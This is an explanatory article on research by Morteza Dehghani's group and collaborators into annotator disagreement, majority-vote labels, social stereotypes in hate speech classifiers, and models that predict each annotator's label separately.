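# Morteza Dehghani on annotator disagreement and social stereotypes in training labels

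## What is lost when annotators' judgments become one label?

Morteza Dehghani is a professor of psychology and computer science at the University of Southern California (USC). His research group studies moral language, prejudice and hate in large collections of text, and part of its work examines the labels AI systems learn from. His faculty page at USC Dornsife lists a 2011 chapter on moral decision-making in *Machine Ethics* and *The Atlas of Language Analysis in Psychology* (2022), which he edited with R. Boyd.

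A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, depends almost entirely on the labels it is trained on. Annotators, the people who assign the labels, read thousands of posts and mark each one as hate speech or not. Training then adjusts the classifier to match their labels as closely as possible. If the annotators tend to miss attacks on one group, or to see hatred in any mention of another, the classifier learns to make the same errors across all the posts it sorts.

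Because any one annotator can make a mistake, projects usually ask several to label each post. When their answers differ, the common solution is majority vote: the post gets the label that most of its annotators chose, and the other votes aren't used to train the classifier. This loses almost no useful information for a question like whether a post mentions Paris. But labeling hate speech is subjective, meaning that informed, careful people can disagree without either being mistaken, so the discarded votes may be worth keeping.

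### Who wrote what

In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, then at USC, and Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, then at Google Research, argue for keeping each annotator's judgments and build a model that predicts each annotator's label separately. Dehghani is not an author of that paper, but he co-wrote *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023) with Davani, Mohammad Atari and Brendan Kennedy. That study ties labels and classifier errors to social stereotypes. The same four posted a preprint of it in 2021, with "Human-Like" in the title instead of "Normative".

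The criticisms of majority vote set out below are those of Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran in the 2022 paper. People understandably confuse that paper with the 2023 one, because both belong to one line of research. Both use the Gab Hate Corpus, a dataset from Dehghani's group, and the 2023 paper cites the 2022 one in support when it questions training on the majority's answer alone. Dehghani also advised Davani's doctorate at USC, according to Dawson (2020), in *USC Student Develops AI Tools To Tackle Hate Speech, Hate Crimes*. According to Davani's website, Davani began an internship with Google's Ethical AI team in May 2021 and in April 2022 defended a thesis on building annotator biases into models of subjective language.

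### The Gab Hate Corpus

*Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari, Davani and colleagues, 2022) presents 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network with many "alt-right" users and a high rate of hate speech. Dehghani is the paper's corresponding author, and his grant paid for the work. The coding scheme draws on legal precedent, earlier schemes, and definitions in psychology and sociology. Its definition of hate speech covers language intended to attack the dignity of a group of people, by inciting violence or hatred against them or by encouraging others to incite violence.

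Annotators marked separately whether a Gab post degraded human beings, called for violence, or was vulgar or offensive, and which group it targeted. To get a single yes-or-no label, Kennedy, Jin, Davani and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, counted a post as hate if it was labeled "human degradation" or "calls for violence". By that rule, 2,027 of the 24,353 posts in their training set, or about 8%, were hateful.

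Eighteen undergraduate research assistants in psychology labelled the posts after reading a coding manual and passing a test of about thirty messages. Davani, Atari and colleagues call them experts, in contrast to the untrained members of the public in another part of their study, and describe them as "mostly young, educated, liberal adults". At least three of them labelled each post. The 2022 paper gives a total of 86,529 labels, an average of 3.13 per post, while the 2023 paper gives a total of 91,967. The workload was very uneven, with a mean of 4,807 posts per annotator and a standard deviation of 3,185.

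### How much did they disagree?

For a single post, the two papers measure disagreement in different ways. Suppose n₁ annotators chose "hate" and n₀ chose "not hate", with n annotators in all. The 2023 paper uses item disagreement, the share of annotator pairs who gave the post different labels:

d = n₁n₀ / [n(n − 1)/2]

The 2022 paper uses the variance of the labels:

σ² = n₁n₀ / n²

If two annotators label a post "hate" and one labels it "not hate", two of the three pairs of annotators disagree, so item disagreement is d = 2×1/3 = 0.67. The variance is 2×1/9 = 0.22. Both measures are zero for unanimous posts. Variance never exceeds 0.25, its value for an even split, while item disagreement reaches 1 when a post has just two annotators and they differ. An advantage of item disagreement is that, on average, it equals the chance that two randomly drawn annotators would disagree, however many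 people rated the post. Variance comes out too low when there are few raters.

In this corpus, the choice between the two measures hardly matters. With three labels on a post, each measure can take only two values, one for a unanimous panel and one for a split. This makes both measures coarse. A post that half of all possible annotators would find hateful splits a panel of three 75% of the time, and a post that only one in ten would find hateful splits it 27% of the time, but the two splits get the same score.

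To summarise a whole dataset, researchers usually report Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the average share of agreeing pairs, and Pₑ is the share expected if everyone assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For a yes-or-no label, a prevalence-adjusted version fixes Pₑ at one half, however rare "yes" is, which reduces the formula to 2P − 1.

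Kappa and adjusted kappa, two measures of annotator agreement, give very different results for the Gab Hate Corpus. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a survey of hate speech datasets, lists a kappa of 0.23 and an adjusted kappa of 0.67 for the "human degradation" label. For "calls for violence", the figures are 0.28 and 0.97.

The gap arises because positive cases are rare. Suppose two annotators read 100 posts and each mark ten as hateful, with five in common. They agree on 90 posts. But two people marking ten posts each at random would agree on about 82, nearly all of them posts that neither had marked, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. The adjusted version gives 0.80. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), also from Dehghani's group, gives the scarcity of positive cases as the reason for preferring the adjusted figure. Rarity also affected kappa in the recent moderation data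 in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), where raw agreement on which posts were scams exceeded 97%, but kappa was reduced, partly because scams were so rare.

Both figures are correct, but the adjusted one makes agreement look stronger than it was, because most of the agreement was about harmless posts. Together, 0.23 and 0.67 imply that pairs of annotators agreed about 83.5% of the time, against about 79% by chance, which fits a corpus where roughly 12% of individual labels are "degrading". When one annotator marked a post as degrading, a second would have done so only about a third of the time. If nearly every post had three annotators, they must have split 2 to 1 on about a quarter of all posts.

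Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) also independently found low agreement on the corpus's hate labels. In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, they report a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure closely related to kappa) of 0.25, the lowest of the seven datasets they compared.

### Three charges against majority vote

So there is a good deal of disagreement for majority vote to remove. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran object to removing it on three grounds.

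One thing lost is the minority view. If the people who read a post differently make up a small part of the annotator pool, their votes will rarely decide its label. The paper cites evidence that such differences are not random. Waseem (2016) found that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. Patton and colleagues (2019) found that people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Such annotators may well know best what a phrase means where they live, but crowdsourcing platforms have very few of them.

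The next criticism is that similar posts can get opposite labels just because different people rated them. Suppose two posts contain the same phrase and don't differ in any way that matters. Three of six annotators read each post. Annotators A, B and C always find the phrase hateful, while D, E and F never do.

| Post | Labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: hate, B: hate, D: not hate | Hate |
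| 2 | C: hate, E: not hate, F: not hate | Not hate |

The classifier now has to learn that the same phrase both is and is not hate speech, even though no annotator changed their mind. When the six annotators are evenly split, every way of dividing them into two panels of three produces opposite majority labels. If four of the six found the phrase hateful, the labels would still conflict in 40% of the possible divisions. The individual labels show a learnable pattern, that A, B and C object to this phrase, but majority voting turns it into noise.

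The remaining objection is that taking a majority on each post separately ignores the correlation between an annotator's judgments on different posts. Someone with a high bar for hate speech applies it to every post they read. In the Gab Hate Corpus, the average annotator read about one post in six, so one person's threshold can push thousands of votes in the same direction, and these errors do not cancel out as independent ones would. The correlation is also useful information. If D has passed over the same phrase a hundred times, we learn more about D than about the post when D next answers "not hate".

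How serious each objection is depends on the proposed remedy. Inconsistency is largely a problem of small panels. If all six annotators had read both posts, the votes on the two would have been identical, so a larger budget would fix much of the problem. Adding annotators from the same pool would not help the minority, because its share of the vote would stay the same. On correlation, statisticians already have methods that estimate each annotator's tendencies. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran acknowledge this but object that these methods still produce one label per post, so the classifier is trained on the same label whether the vote was nearly even or unanimous.

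### Disagreement as error

Those methods come from an older tradition that has a strong case. Dawid and Skene (1979) assumed that every item has a true label, which annotators report with some error. Their procedure starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each annotator departs from them and in which direction. It then recalculates the probable true label of every item, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

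Weighting annotators by accuracy already improves on a majority vote. If both labels are equally common, an annotator who is right nine times in ten contributes odds of 9 to 1 for the label they choose. Two annotators who are each right six times in ten together contribute only 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, so the more accurate annotator outweighs them both. When a task has a right answer, this weighting is desirable, and keeping the careless votes for the sake of diversity would make the classifier worse.

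On a subjective task, the same method can do harm. Because the true labels are unknown, it judges an annotator's accuracy only by agreement with other annotators. Activists who consistently see hatred where most crowd workers do not will get a high estimated error rate and lose influence, and the more consistent they are, the more confidently the method will discount them.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran treat hate speech detection as a markedly subjective task, though they allow that people may contest which tasks count as subjective. The Gab Hate Corpus is hard to fit with this view. Sarumi and colleagues class its guidelines as prescriptive, meaning that they discourage annotators from following their own views. The project's eighteen annotators were supposed to apply one definition, and by that standard a 2-to-1 split means that someone misapplied the manual. A platform with a written rule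 might reasonably treat disagreement the same way. But the definition depends on whether a post intends to attack a group's dignity, and two people can study the same manual and still read a stranger's intentions differently.

Careless reading and real differences of outlook both produce a low kappa, so kappa alone cannot distinguish them. Krippendorff (2011) separated random variation, which occurs in any human coding, from systematic disagreement, which follows from features of the text or of the annotators. One way to tell them apart is to estimate how consistent annotators are with themselves, as Gordon and colleagues (2021) did to separate stable opinions from noise. Another is to look for a pattern in who disagrees and about what, since slips of attention should have little to do with an annotator's opinion of the group a post mentions, such as Muslims or women.

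## Do social stereotypes show up in hate speech labels and classifiers?

If annotators' votes depend partly on what they think of the group a post mentions, some of their disagreement is not random, and a majority vote could carry a shared prejudice into the training data. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues looked for this bias in three studies: a survey of ordinary Americans, an analysis of the Gab Hate Corpus, and a test of classifiers trained on that corpus.

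All three rely on the Stereotype Content Model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002. It places social groups along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how good people take a group's intentions to be, and competence is how able they think the group is to act on them. In the United States, according to the 2021 version by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, people tend to see Christians as warm and competent, rich people as competent but cold, elderly people as warm but not competent, and homeless people as neither. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) explains that groups seen as neither warm nor competent attract contempt, harassment and neglect. Researchers have reproduced the model in several cultures, but there are competing models. Koch and colleagues (2016) found that people sort groups mainly by agency and by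 how conservative or progressive they seem, and did not find warmth to be a separate dimension.

*Hatred is in the Eye of the Annotator* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2020), a conference abstract with Shreya Havaldar as a fifth author, covered only the corpus's trained annotators and a classifier. The 2021 preprint added the survey, and the 2023 paper added two more classifiers. The 2023 paper also changed "human-like" stereotypes to "normative" ones in its title, meaning stereotypes common in a society. The new title was an improvement, because the corpus and classifier studies inferred stereotypes from word associations in text and didn't measure any person's beliefs.

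### The survey

For Study 1, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recruited 1,228 US adults, stratified by age, gender, ethnicity and politics. They dropped 371 who failed a check of whether they understood the definition of hate speech, which left 857. Each participant rated a typical member of each of eight groups (women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews, communists, liberals, African Americans and gay people) on scales from 1 to 8. The warmth score combined ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness, and the competence score came from a single question about intelligence. Participants then labelled 56 Gab posts, seven per group, on which the corpus's own annotators had disagreed.

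Each extra point of perceived competence was associated with 3% more hate labels. If someone who gives a group the lowest competence score labels three of its seven posts hateful, the model predicts that someone who gives it the highest score would label about 3.7 hateful. Warmth had no statistically significant effect, but it could still matter, because average warmth and competence ratings across the eight groups correlate at about 0.9, which makes their effects hard to separate.

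The authors also gave each participant a "tendency" score from the Rasch model, a method that comes from educational testing. On an exam, the model estimates how able each person is and how difficult each question is from the pattern of right answers. Hate speech labels have no answer key here, so a "hate" label takes the place of a right answer:

P(hate) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ is a participant's tendency to see hate in posts about a given group, and b is how hard it is to see hate in a particular post. When the two are equal, the chance of a hate label is 50%. Each additional point of competence was associated with a θ 0.07 higher, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 51.7%. Everyone labelled the same seven posts about each group, so in a Rasch model θ depends only on the number of hate labels. Dehghani and his colleagues had already analysed that number, so this result isn't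 separate evidence.

The paper also reports that participants disagreed less with others about groups they saw as competent (β = −0.29), but this result needs care because the printed formula for disagreement measures agreement. It divides the number of people who gave the *same* label as the participant by the number who labelled the post, and the 2021 version makes the same mistake in words. If the analysis used this formula, the finding would reverse. More likely only the description is wrong, since the rest of the paper treats the quantity as disagreement, but confirming this would require the code.

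The paper also misstates the size of the effect, saying that the odds of disagreement rise by 25.2% for each point of competence lost. A β of −0.29 multiplies the odds by e^(−0.29), or 0.75, for each point gained, so they fall by 25.2% per point gained but rise by about 34% per point lost. The printed standard error of 0.001 also looks wrong. It was 0.034 when the paper's analysis was rerun with all 1,228 participants, and adding people should not make an estimate 34 times less certain. In that rerun, all three competence effects kept their direction but shrank by a third or more.

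### Stereotypes measured from text

The corpus's eighteen annotators never rated any groups, so Study 2 took its stereotypes from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program called GloVe computes the vectors from which words occur near each other, in this case in English Wikipedia, and words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. The competence score for a group term *s*, such as "Muslim", is its average similarity to the 192 words *w* in a dictionary of competence that psychologists had compiled:

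Competence(s) = (1/192) × Σ cos(s, w)

The warmth score comes from a 184-word dictionary in the same way. "Man" had the highest competence score, at 0.22, and "elder" had the highest warmth score, at 0.19.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues then compared the groups' warmth and competence scores with item disagreement, the share of annotator pairs who gave a post different labels, in the 5,535 posts that mention at least one group. Both higher warmth (β = −2.62) and higher competence (β = −5.27) went with less disagreement. These coefficients look large because they describe a change of one full unit, while the competence scores span only 0.25. An increase of one standard deviation in competence (0.04) multiplies the odds of disagreement by about 0.81, which would lower a 25% chance of disagreement to about 21%. For warmth, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about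 0.92.

Groups with higher competence scores also received fewer hate labels from the majority (β = −7.77), the reverse of the survey result. The authors offer two explanations. The corpus's annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training had stressed the effects of hate speech on marginalised groups, so they may have been especially alert to attacks on groups that others look down on. Alternatively, the posts differed. The survey used seven contested posts for every group, but Gab users do not attack all groups equally, and the groups with low competence scores may have received more hate.

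A simpler explanation may be that "competence" means different things in the two studies, so their results don't really contradict each other. A table in the paper's appendix lists the participants' ratings and the word-vector scores for the survey's eight groups, and the two are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07 for competence and 0.09 for warmth. Participants rated Jews the most competent of the eight, for example, while the word vectors put them below women, liberals, immigrants and communists. With only eight groups, these correlations are rough estimates, and people may hide their stereotypes when a survey asks about them directly. Still, the two measures seem to capture different things, so the survey can't be used to validate the word-vector scores.

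### The classifiers' errors

In Study 3, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained three classifiers on the corpus's majority labels. Two of them, BERT and RoBERTa, are language models already trained on large amounts of other text. The third, a support vector machine (SVM), used only how often each word appeared in a post. They trained each classifier 100 times, on a different random 80% of the posts each time, and tested it on the rest. None was very accurate. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average F1 score was 48.2 for BERT, 47.7 for RoBERTa and 35.4 for the SVM. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags).

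Mistakes were very uneven across groups. BERT's ratio of false positives, harmless posts flagged as hate, ran from 0.03 for posts mentioning "Buddhist" to 1.00 for "bisexual". The authors then used regressions to relate each group's errors to its word-vector scores, with these coefficients:

| Type of error and group score | BERT | RoBERTa | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, by competence | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
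| False positives, by warmth | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| False negatives, by competence | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| False negatives, by warmth | −0.04 | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

All three classifiers produced more false positives for groups with lower warmth or competence scores. There was no consistent pattern in false negatives, the hateful posts that a classifier missed. BERT and the SVM missed more hate against groups with low competence scores, while RoBERTa missed more against groups with high ones.

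The size of these effects is unclear. The authors report that one point more competence was associated with 20.3% fewer false positives from BERT, but they do not state the scale. If they used the raw similarity score, a difference of one standard deviation (0.04) would change false positives by less than 1%. On the 1-to-8 scale that the appendix uses to compare the two kinds of score, it would change them by about 3%. A typical difference between groups would come to 20% only if a "point" is itself a standard deviation.

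The p-values, most of them below .001, are also too small. Over 100 runs, each post appears in the test set about 20 times, and the regression treats each repeat as an independent observation. The 13 predictions for the term "non-binary" could all concern a single post.

### Did the classifiers learn the annotators' stereotypes?

All of these results are associations, and something other than biased labelling could have produced them, despite the word "learn" in the paper's title. If a word like "Muslim" appears mostly in hateful posts, a classifier will associate it with hate even when every label is correct. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) gives this kind of spurious correlation as a reason why automated moderation flags neutral statements about groups that are often targets of hate. According to the Stereotype Content Model, people direct the most hostility at groups they see as cold and incompetent.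 So the false positives in Study 3 could come from what Gab's users wrote, even if the annotators weren't biased.

The same difficulty affects the result on disagreement. Most posts in the corpus are harmless and get unanimous labels, so a group that users attack more often will also have more borderline posts for annotators to disagree about. The authors repeated Study 2 with a control for how often the dataset mentions each group, and the competence coefficient barely changed, from −5.27 to −5.32. But the difficulty comes from the share of mentions that are hateful, which this control does not capture.

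The SVM had no pre-trained word vectors, so its errors cannot come from stereotypes in other text. They must come from the Gab posts or their labels, but the SVM results don't show which.

The study's measure of error is also circular, because it scores the classifiers against majority labels that may themselves be biased. If two annotators overlook an attack on immigrants and one catches it, a classifier that flags the post is counted as producing a false positive. Such 2-to-1 splits were more common for the groups with low scores, so some of the apparent bias may come from cases where the classifier's label matched the outvoted annotator's. The study's stated limitations mostly concern its scope. It covered only English, one dataset and US participants, used one theory of stereotypes, and relied in the survey on what people were willing to say about their own stereotypes.

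### Changing only the group

A cleaner test is to change only the group a sentence names. Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) did this in *Socially Responsible Hate Speech Detection* with 300 pairs of sentences about gender and race, in English and Portuguese. Their classifiers labeled the two sentences differently in 8% of pairs on average, ranging from 1% to 16% depending on the classifier and its training data.

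Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, inserted the names of seven groups into the same 333 sentence templates. All five detectors gave higher hate scores when the sentence named gay people, Black people or Muslims, and lower scores when it named women or disabled people. The name alone therefore affects the score, which partly supports Study 3, but the ranking of the groups fits that study less well. Disabled people are a standard example of a group that Americans see as warm but not competent, and in Study 3 competence had the larger coefficient for false positives, so one would expect detectors to flag sentences about disabled people too often rather than too rarely.

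Newer systems seem to behave differently. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models in September 2026 on 421 templates and found that most gaps in false positives came from differences between the test posts. One model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless posts about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. When the wording was the same for every group, the excess was 3.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 7.8). Many of the original errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups. Study 3 also compared different posts about different groups, so differences between the posts could explain part of its pattern too.

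Only the gap in missed hate speech remained. Two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Their explanations for the misses often cited "personal dislike" of an individual, and adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. Warmth and competence ratings do not obviously predict this gap, since the survey's participants rated women near the top on both.

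Older, purpose-built detectors still produce false positives. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Google's Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful posts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. The detectors also mistook a sentence beginning "Gay people are awesome" for hate.

### Do annotators label by group?

Research on human raters since 2023 supports the general idea that labels depend on both the annotator and the group being discussed. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed about 136,000 labels from some 8,000 people. For each combination of an annotator trait and a target group, they compared annotators who had the trait with those who did not. Their labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations, or 46%. Annotators were slightly but not reliably more sensitive to hate against their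 own group, with ten of 16 significant differences in that direction and six in the other.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, draw a more cautious conclusion from part of the same data. Once their model gave every annotator and every post its own baseline, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. Only combinations did, such as age with ideology, or education with the number of hedging words in a post. The same was true in a second dataset, but in a third, how much annotators valued protecting vulnerable people did have a clear effect. The patterns varied so much between datasets that they warn against applying findings from one to another. Their results are compatible with those of Giorgi and colleagues, who also looked at combinations, but suggest that knowing an annotator's gender or race tells us little until we know what the post contains.

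Other recent papers agree that identity matters but differ on how. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised labels to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examines. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) finds this bias in a series of experiments on flagging. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), however, outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings only to content about Asians. If people simply protected their own group, outsiders would have given lower ratings in every case.

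Language models do not reproduce these human patterns when asked to play a person with given traits. Giorgi and colleagues had a model label the same posts in the role of each annotator and found significant differences in only 65 of the 1,950 combinations, or 3.3%. Where both people and the model showed a bias, the strength and direction of the two biases were uncorrelated (r = −0.11). The models were small and are now old, but Wang and Song found the gap for women in current ones. Replacing human raters with a language model therefore does not remove uneven treatment of groups.

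The broad claim that labels vary with the combination of annotator and target has held up fairly well. The specific claim about competence has not had a comparable test. The 2023 survey measured how warm or competent annotators thought each group was, but neither Giorgi and colleagues nor Maurer and colleagues examined this.

### Would a more diverse team help?

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues recommend drawing annotators from different ideological and social backgrounds, because such annotators are less likely to agree on overprotecting a favoured group or ignoring attacks on a disliked one. They also suggest modelling their disagreement instead of discarding it.

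Diversity should help with prejudices that differ between the people on a team, but it will do less about a stereotype that most of society shares, because most members of a representative team will share it too. The survey's sample was about as diverse as such a team could be, and its labels still varied with perceived competence. The majority would also still outvote a few members of a targeted group, who may not agree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) warns that splitting annotators into insiders and outsiders flattens real differences within communities. Maurer and colleagues propose collecting extra labels only for the kinds of posts on which particular groups of readers differ, which may be a better use of a limited budget. For posts with slurs aimed at women, that would mean asking many women of different backgrounds.

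## Can a model learn each annotator's view instead?

Recruiting a more varied team of annotators achieves little if training then uses only their majority label. In 2022 Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed a multi-annotator model that predicts each annotator's label and takes a vote only at the end. They built it on BERT, a language model that is now old, and later researchers have replaced most parts of the design, but several still predict individual labels before counting votes.

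### One encoder and eighteen heads

For the Gab Hate Corpus, BERT first turns post *i* into a list of 768 numbers, hᵢ, that represents its content. This part of the model, the encoder, is the same for all annotators. The model also has eighteen small output layers, called heads, one per annotator. Head *j* turns hᵢ into pᵢⱼ, the probability that annotator *j* would label the post hateful.

Most annotators never read most posts, so training compares each head only with the labels its annotator actually gave. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is a sum over those labels:

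L = Σᵢ Σⱼ∈A(i) loss(yᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

Here A(i) is the set of annotators who read post *i*, and yᵢⱼ is annotator *j*'s label. If annotators 2, 7 and 11 read a post, training on that post updates their three heads and the encoder, but not the other fifteen heads. The head for an annotator with few labels still benefits from what the encoder has learned from the other annotators' labels.

To classify a new post, the model takes the majority of all eighteen predictions. The same simulated annotators therefore judge every post, whichever three people would have read it. A minority view still loses this vote, so keeping it in the model helps only if someone uses the predictions separately. The authors suggest, for example, that an international platform could adjust one model's predictions to different value systems.

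They also tried two other designs. The ensemble trains eighteen separate copies of BERT, each on one annotator's labeled posts. The multi-label version keeps the shared encoder, but a single output layer produces all eighteen probabilities. If each head in the separate-heads design is one linear layer, as the paper describes, the multi-label version can represent exactly the same predictions as that design, so any difference in their scores must come from how they were trained.

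### Was it "same or better"?

The paper's abstract promises "same or better performance" than training on majority labels. On the Gab corpus, the authors trained each model on four fifths of the posts and tested it on the rest, rotating the fifths and repeating the whole procedure five times:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, majority label | F1, individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
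| Trained on majority labels | 49.53 | 68.78 | 57.32 | not given | 20.5 |
| Separate heads | 59.03 | 59.98 | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 |
| Multi-label | 66.02 | 50.16 | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 |
| Ensemble | 63.98 | 46.09 | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 |

Separate heads scored 2.2 points higher than majority training and took about 9% longer to train. The ensemble took nearly eight times as long as majority training and had the lowest F1 on majority labels, presumably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a whole model.

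Part of the gain may come from how readily each model flags a post. For every 100 hateful posts, the majority-trained model flagged about 139 posts, the separate heads 102 and the multi-label version 76. Adjusting each model's threshold could narrow the gaps. Other training choices can affect scores by more than the 2.2-point difference. In the 2023 stereotype study, a BERT classifier trained on the same corpus's majority labels scored only 48.2.

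The majority-trained model and the separate heads disagreed on 1,945 posts, and the heads matched the human majority on about two thirds of them. Most often, the majority-trained model had flagged a harmless post, typically one containing a slur or the name of a social group. Separate heads might therefore reduce the uneven false positives that the 2023 study found, but the 2022 paper doesn't report errors by group.

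In the second dataset, GoEmotions, 82 people labelled Reddit comments for emotions, with three to five people per comment. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran treated six emotions as six yes-or-no tasks. With all 82 annotators, separate heads did better than training on the majority vote for joy and sadness and worse for the other four. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, including six with fewer than 100. Since only 1.6% to 4% of labels were positive, some heads had no positive examples.

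When the authors kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads scored higher than majority training on four of the six tasks. They led by less than a point on each of those four and trailed by more than a point on each of the other two, and the ranges over repeated runs largely overlapped. Both methods averaged 45.3 over the six tasks. With all 82 annotators, the heads averaged 45.2 and majority training 46.0.

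So "same" is a fair description when each annotator has labeled plenty of items, but the method did slightly worse with many annotators who each labeled few items. The evidence for "better" comes from only one corpus.

None of this shows that a head has learned its own annotator's outlook. Much of the F1 of 63.20 on individual labels could reflect what all eighteen annotators had in common. The paper doesn't report how well the majority-trained model would predict the same labels, or how well one annotator's head would predict another's.

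### Predicted disagreement as a warning

Separate predictions also let us measure the model's uncertainty by the variance of the heads' votes, which again can't exceed 0.25. For the post "Are the democrats guilty of treason?", seven of the eighteen heads (39%) predicted "hate", so the variance was 7 × 11 / 18² = 0.24. One in four of the post's human annotators had called it hateful.

On the Gab corpus, mean uncertainty was 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not. A platform could therefore use the model's label when uncertainty is low and send the other posts to a human moderator.

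The breakdown by type of answer is less impressive:

| Prediction | Mean uncertainty when right | Mean uncertainty when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not hate | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Hate | 0.140 | 0.199 |

Most of the overall gap comes from the very large number of easy, harmless posts. For hateful posts, the model's uncertainty was nearly the same for those it caught (0.140) and those it missed (0.141). Within each kind of prediction, though, uncertainty still helps identify errors, so a moderator who checks uncertain "not hate" predictions should find more missed hateful posts than one who checks confident ones.

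The paper also suggests automatically changing doubtful "not hate" predictions to "hate", which seems riskier. The model's precision and recall imply that it correctly passed more than twenty harmless posts for every hateful post it missed. If even 5% of those harmless posts looked doubtful, the change would create more errors than it fixed.

Variance across heads tracked human disagreement better than two standard measures of uncertainty: the classifier's output probability and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. However, a single model trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well as the heads, with a correlation of 0.47. A platform that only wants to flag likely disagreement may therefore not need to model individual annotators.

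### What stands in the way

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran acknowledge the method's limits. Eighteen heads add little computation, but one dataset they mention has more than 8,000 annotators, and crowd workers often label only a few examples each. Many datasets include only the majority label or a percentage, so there are no individual labels to train the heads on. Privacy is also a concern, because each head models one person's reactions to hate speech, and in a small pool of annotators it may be possible to identify that person.

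They also warn that a developer who wants to match the majority label more closely could give less weight to heads whose predictions often differ from it, which might marginalise minority views even more than majority voting does. They come close to this when they propose keeping only the "top-performing" heads to help with annotators who have few labels. That could be harmless if performance means predicting the head's own annotator, but not if it means predicting the majority.

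### Adding a new annotator cheaply

A model with a separate output head for each annotator has no head for someone who wasn't in the original pool. Dehghani's group took up this problem in *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024). A small group of annotators first labels every post, and a multi-annotator model learns from their labels. Each new annotator then labels only a few posts, between 16 and 128 in the experiments, and a copy of the model continues training on those.

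To test this, the group built the Moral Foundations Subjective Corpus, in which 24 people labelled each of 2,000 Reddit posts as having moral content or not. The annotators were undergraduates at a private US university who had four training sessions. They also marked which moral concerns a post raised, such as harm, loyalty or equality, recorded how confident they were, and filled in psychological questionnaires, including one on personality. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.26. Because every annotator labelled every post, researchers can compare them on the same material.

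When six of the 24 annotators labelled everything, which the paper counts as 25% of the budget, the adapted models reached an average F1 of 79.8. A multi-annotator model trained on everyone's full labels scored 77.6, which is 2.24 points lower before rounding. The 25% leaves out the labels from the other 18 annotators. Counting 128 from each would raise it to about 30%, which is still a large saving.

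This result may be weak evidence that a model can learn individual views. With only 16 labels from each new annotator, the average score was already 79.5, so the next 112 labels added almost nothing. The scores are also close to what a program would get by always answering "moral". Annotators called 64% of posts moral on average, so that program would have an F1 of about 77 or 78 if, as seems likely, the paper's F1 is for the "moral" label.

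The Brexit dataset is a harder test. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three researchers with Western backgrounds labelled its 1,120 tweets for hate speech, and about 13% of the labels were positive. With half the budget, the best adapted model scored 51.3, compared with 47.5 for a comparable multi-annotator model with the full budget.

Adaptation also made the models' performance more even across annotators. In the smaller of the two RoBERTa models that Golazizian and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of F1 across the six annotators fell from 16.8 points to 9.3 at half budget. On the moral corpus it fell only slightly, from 12.8 to 11.7 at a quarter of the budget. Random sampling, which gave the best average there, raised it slightly, to 13.4.

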